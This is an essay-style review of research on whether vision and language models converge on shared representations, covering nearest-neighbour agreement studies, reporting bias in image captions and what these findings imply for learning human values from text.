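*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a testable version of the argument for scale. It treats pictures and text as projections of the same underlying reality, and predicts that as models improve, those trained on pictures and those trained on text will come to represent the world in the same way. If the hypothesis is right, a model trained on enough text would lose little by never being trained on pictures.

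One reason Huh and colleagues give is that each new task rules out some ways of representing the world, so fewer remain for a model that can do many tasks. Larger models can also get closer to whichever representation is best. Finally, they suggest that neural networks' tendency to find simple solutions is stronger in larger networks.

If two accounts fit the data equally well, a shared bias towards simple solutions could lead every large model to agree on the same one, whether or not it is true. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, sees no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that simplicity barely distinguishes a person's values from their exact opposite.

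Huh and colleagues also prove that representations converge in an idealised world, where every event has exactly one picture and one description, and no two events share either. Certain standard training methods then produce representations in which the similarity of two observations a and b is, up to a constant,

K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If gulls and harbours occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log 4, or 1.39. Because each picture matches one description, the probabilities are the same for pictures as for descriptions, and so are the similarities.

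The proof doesn't apply if several events share a description, or if one kind of data can't express something that the other can. Huh and colleagues' example is the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write but hard to show in a picture. In such cases they expect agreement to rise only to a limit set by how much information the two kinds of data share and by the capacity of the models. Two people with different values who describe themselves in the same words are such a case, because one text corresponds to two different facts.

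To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten others that a language model represented most similarly. If three of the ten captions belong to three of the ten pictures, the score for that pair is 0.3. The overall score is the average over all pairs:

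score = (1/n) Σ |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k.

Here n is the number of pairs, k is the number of neighbours, and N_image(i) and N_text(i) are the neighbours of pair i according to each model. Perfect agreement gives a score of 1, and chance gives about 0.01.

Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. Agreement also rose when captions were more detailed. But the highest score was only 0.16, so the models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with a lot left to explain.

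### Agreement in a set of 15 million

An item's ten nearest neighbours in a set of 1,024 may not be very similar to it. If the set contains only a few pictures of cars, they will be among the nearest neighbours of any other car in both models. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore looked for the neighbours of the same 1,024 items in much larger collections, up to 15 million captioned pictures. In a collection that large, the nearest neighbour of a car in a vision model might be a car photographed from the same angle, while in a language model it might be a caption about the same make of car.

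Agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or one neighbour in 125, and agreement on the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. These scores are still far above chance, but very low for models that are supposed to be converging on the same representation.

Koepke and colleagues checked whether any two models would disagree this much in such a large collection. Pairs of language models, and pairs of vision models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between vision and language models also held up as the collection grew if they were compared on the nearest 1% of items, which is 150,000 in the largest collection, instead of the nearest ten. The two kinds of model agree about which things are broadly alike, such as cars, but much less about which cars are most alike.

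Koepke and colleagues found that more capable language models no longer agreed more with vision models when they compared the ten nearest neighbours among a million items. Agreement rose with capability again when they compared the nearest 1% instead. They also repeated the original test, with 1,024 pairs, on 55 language models. Agreement levelled off among newer models when they ranked the models by tests of reasoning and knowledge, but continued to rise somewhat when they ranked them by how well they predicted text. They used only one family of vision models in this test, so agreement might still rise if the vision and language models were both larger.

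Short captions leave out most of what a picture shows, which could explain the disagreement. To test this, Koepke and colleagues had a model write captions of up to 500 words for a set of labelled pictures. Agreement between vision and language models rose with caption length, but only up to 100 to 250 words. It reached 83–92% of the agreement between two vision models on a measure that mainly reflects the broadest differences between pictures, but only 51–58% on one that ranks all the distances between pictures. Within single categories, however, the second measure rose to 77–85% of the agreement between vision models, which is harder to explain if the two kinds of model disagree mainly about details.

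### Correcting for the size of the models

Larger models can also seem to agree more just because they are larger. Gröger, Wen and Brbić found two reasons for this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). The first is width, which is how many numbers a model uses to represent each item. The widest language model in their study used eight times as many numbers per caption as there were captions, and with that many numbers, some measures find similarities even between sets of random data. The second is depth, the number of layers in a model. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models get more chances at a high score.

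Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions, so that pictures no longer go with their own captions, and calculating the score again. They do this many times and find the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed. An observed score below this threshold becomes zero. Otherwise the corrected score is

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold).

For example, an observed score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 gives a corrected score of 0.15/0.75 = 0.2. When the original score is the best match among all pairs of layers, the search over all layers is repeated for every shuffle, so the threshold also accounts for the extra chances of getting a high score by luck.

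They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the original 1,024 pictures. On a common measure that compares the whole pattern of similarities, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When agreement was measured on the ten nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that better models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart items are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

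The local agreement that Gröger and colleagues found seems to contradict Koepke and colleagues, who found that agreement on close neighbours collapses. Koepke and colleagues point out that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the set, the same share at which they found stable agreement, so they would call "coarse" what Gröger and colleagues call "local". If a harbour picture's ten nearest neighbours all show coasts and boats, two models could agree on those ten without agreeing on which harbour is most like it. This explanation is convincing because large collections can distinguish agreement on the broad category from agreement on the closest match, and a set of 1,024 can't. Together, the two studies suggest that vision and language models do agree, and agree more as they become more capable, but mostly about broad categories.

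That agreement can still be useful. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) took many words and found, for each one, the direction in a model's internal activity that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then used 1,446 words to calculate a rotation that maps these directions in a text-only language model onto those in a model that also accepts pictures. The rotation also worked for words they hadn't used to calculate it. They took the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" directions in the text-only model, rotated it, and added it to the second model's representation of a photo of a dog. The second model then answered that the photo showed an elephant.

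The second model had learned from pictures paired with text, which could have made this easier. But rotated directions also worked in image classifiers that had never seen text. So a text-only model learns enough about common objects for its concepts to line up with those of a model trained only on pictures. Telling an elephant from a dog is a broad distinction, however, so this result is consistent with those of Koepke and colleagues. Murphy and Brostow compared language models with each other and found that agreement rose with size only up to about a billion adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards.

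Agreement also varies from item to item. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, sorted pictures by how similarly four vision models represented them. Agreement between vision and language models was up to twice as high on pictures that the vision models represented alike as on the others. An average over many items can therefore hide the items on which models differ most.

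Even if models converged completely, it would still be unclear what they had converged on. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models of all kinds converge on the structure of language, whatever data they learn from. If that is right, models trained on pictures would come to resemble models trained on text even if the text had left something out, so their similarity would not be evidence that the text was complete.

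### What people leave out of captions

Reporting bias is a more direct test of scale, because more text by the same kind of writers will have the same omissions. Kamath and colleagues studied four kinds of language that people seldom use in captions. They searched LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned pictures from the web, for terms such as "left of" or "before". For each kind, they read 100 matching captions to estimate how many used the words to describe something visible.

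Kamath and colleagues also tested OpenCLIP models, which learn from LAION to match pictures with captions. The models had to pick the correct caption for a picture, a task on which people make almost no mistakes. To measure the effect of scale, they compared 32 versions that differed in size, amount of training and number of captioned pictures (80 million to two billion). The table shows accuracies for five model sizes.

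| Kind of language | Share of captions | Models' accuracy | Accuracy by guessing | Effect of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial ("left of") | 0.1% | 26–31% | 25% | No improvement |
| Counting ("three light bulbs") | 1.7% | 43–64% | 11% | Improvement, but far too slow to reach human level |
| Negation ("not red") | 0.1% | 12–13% | 25% | Very slight improvement |
| Temporal ("before", "after") | 0.2% | 52–59% | 50% | No improvement |

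The models did worse than chance on negation because they tended to ignore the word "not". Shown a red cup, they would choose "a cup that is not red" because it mentions the right colour. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help overall, and accuracy on counting fell from 43% to 23%. Kamath and colleagues conclude that speakers of other languages leave out the same things.

Although these failures persist, LAION does contain evidence of what "left of" means, since even 0.1% of two billion captions is about two million. The failures are therefore not strictly identification problems. A model can match most pictures to their captions without using that evidence. Sutskever's argument is about a model that predicts its data extremely well, but a model can do well on its training task long before it has to learn everything that would help.

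Commercial models did much better. The best scores among models such as GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 were 98.5% for spatial language, 92% for counting and 97% for temporal language, but only 65% for negation. Stronger models have since replaced all of these. The tested models' developers don't publish their training data, so the scores could come from size, from data collected to teach these skills, or from other changes in training. The scores do show that models of this general type can learn such skills.

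Kamath and colleagues then collected captions for the same 100 pictures under several sets of instructions. Compared with the instructions from a widely used dataset, instructions that asked for all four kinds of language raised the share of captions containing a genuine negation from 2% to 52%, and the share describing something in time from 2% to 44%. Spatial language rose from 8% to 14%, and counting from 23% to 39%. Requiring longer captions without saying what to include mostly produced more of the kinds of language people already used.

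A small experiment suggests that this sort of data helps. Kamath and colleagues trained an existing model on about 26,000 further examples, 39% of which involved counting, and its accuracy on counting rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. With the same number of ordinary examples, it rose only to 50.7%, so most of this modest improvement came from what the examples were about.

### Why colour is different

Larger models overcome reporting bias in some cases. People write "green bananas" more often than "yellow bananas", because a banana's usual colour isn't worth mentioning. In *Are ever larger octopi still influenced by reporting biases?*, Liu and Collier (2022) asked language models for the typical colours of objects. Large models such as GPT-3 and PaLM did significantly better than smaller ones. Their answers were also closer to people's judgements and further from the most common word pairs.

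Reporting bias makes the number of times each colour appears before the word "banana" misleading, but text also contains indirect evidence of what colour bananas are. A recipe may tell readers to wait until the bananas turn yellow, and a children's book may compare the moon to a banana. A small model may learn little more than which words go together, while a larger one can also learn from these clues.

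A model can also easily apply what it learns about a colour from one object to another. Kamath and colleagues note that black shoes are about the same colour as a black horse. But a picture taken before a game looks nothing like one taken before an exam, so a model needs many more examples to learn what "before" looks like, and captions provide very few.

The two studies also tested different kinds of model. Liu and Collier's models predicted text and answered questions about text, while the models in the scaling experiment matched pictures to captions. Some of the difference may therefore come from the training task. Testing colour, counting and time on models of several sizes, all trained on the same data, would make this clearer.

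A larger model may be able to infer some values that people rarely state. For example, it could infer the wish for breathable air from what people write about smog laws, asthma and factory fires. Other facts about values may not carry over from one situation to another. How much someone would give up for a fair division of an inheritance may reveal little about how much they would give up for a fair game of cards. A model might then need separate evidence about each situation, and there may be none for situations that people rarely discuss.

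### How far the results carry over to values

None of these studies measured values directly. They tested whether models agree on which things are similar, whether they can match pictures to captions, and whether they know the colours of common objects. The researchers could check the answers against the pictures or against what people know about the objects. For values, they could check only against a person's own words and actions, which are the evidence in question.

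The reasoning in this research applies to human values better than its numbers do. The limit that Huh and colleagues describe applies to any two records that share only part of their information. Kamath and colleagues explain their results by general habits of communication, and people leave out the obvious in letters as well as in captions. But the share of captions that say "left of" can't be used to estimate how often people mention loyalty. Text may also show the broad kinds of things people care about more clearly than it shows finer comparisons between them, as it does with the contents of pictures, but nobody has tested this.

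Brain studies are a little more relevant because they compare models with people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-scan studies, most of which tested how well a model's internal activity predicts a person's brain activity when both receive the same material. Several found that larger models predict it better. But Lin and colleagues found that this advantage shrinks or even reverses after correcting for the fact that larger models contain more numbers, much as Gröger and colleagues found. Another study found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched brain activity about as well as models trained on billions.

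One study in the review, by Meek and colleagues, used brain scans of people making moral judgements. Training models on moral reasoning, or on the scans themselves, didn't consistently make the models' activity more similar to the brain activity. Of these results, this one is the most relevant to values, but a model could identify what people judge to be wrong without its activity resembling theirs.

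Earlier studies give more direct but mixed evidence on size. Larger models rated words more like people did, but they weren't consistently better at listing what the words brought to mind or at finding values in sentences. A proper test would have models of many sizes, all trained on the same text, predict how particular people would weigh one concern against another in situations those people hadn't written about. If accuracy levelled off well below the rate at which those people match their own answers when asked twice, more text of that kind would be unlikely to help.

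### New kinds of data

Leading models no longer learn from text alone. As with two sources of evidence about a reward, a new kind of data helps if it rules out explanations that text leaves open. For example, if we know a city's distance only from two cities on the equator, we can't tell whether it is in the northern or southern hemisphere. Its distance from Oslo would settle this, but its distance from a third city on the equator would not.

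By this standard, the disagreement between vision and language models is partly good news. If pictures and text led to the same representation, pictures would add nothing except speed. Koepke and colleagues found that vision models agree closely with each other on details that language models arrange differently, so pictures seem to contain information that captions don't. Training a model to match pictures with captions may lose some of this information. Models trained this way agree more with language models, but as Huh and colleagues note, the training rewards them only for capturing what pictures and captions share.

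Pictures can show what nobody thinks worth writing down. A film of a boy throwing a ball shows it coming down again, and a film of a family dinner shows who serves whom. But people choose what to photograph too, so weddings appear more often than commutes. A picture also shows a person's face but not their reasons. Sound recordings add tone of voice, which can reveal that someone who says "I'm fine" is not. Huh and colleagues predicted that better language models would agree more with models trained on other kinds of data. When Koepke and colleagues compared recordings with their written descriptions, they found no such trend for an audio model and a weak one for video. They suggest that the descriptions may have been too short.

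Records of people's actions can show what they give up for the things they care about. Suppose the resident who objects to felling the wood has also paid for soundproof windows. If an observer can infer from the price that the resident's weight on quiet is 1, the letters imply that the weight on wildlife is 3. The observer needs both records to work this out, and must still assume something about how the resident decides what to buy. If the resident bought the windows to keep the house warm, the observer would infer the wrong weights.

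It is less clear whether any of this conveys how feelings guide decisions. In a 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever described a man who stopped feeling emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever thought a model might learn from text whatever the man had lost, but wasn't sure. He also doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, a more cautious view than he held in 2023.

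Developers who run short of human writing can have models write more, but the result is closer to the data they already have than to a new kind of data. Kamath and colleagues found that captions written by GPT-4 also left things out and often got positions and numbers wrong when the instructions asked for them.

In conversation, though, a model can ask the resident directly about a plan that spares the animals. Ordinary chatbot conversations may not provide such answers, since people who want help will mention only what they think the chatbot needs to know. Someone also has to think of the right question. When Kamath and colleagues asked for numbers and positions in their instructions, people gave more of both, but hardly any wrote about what came before or after.
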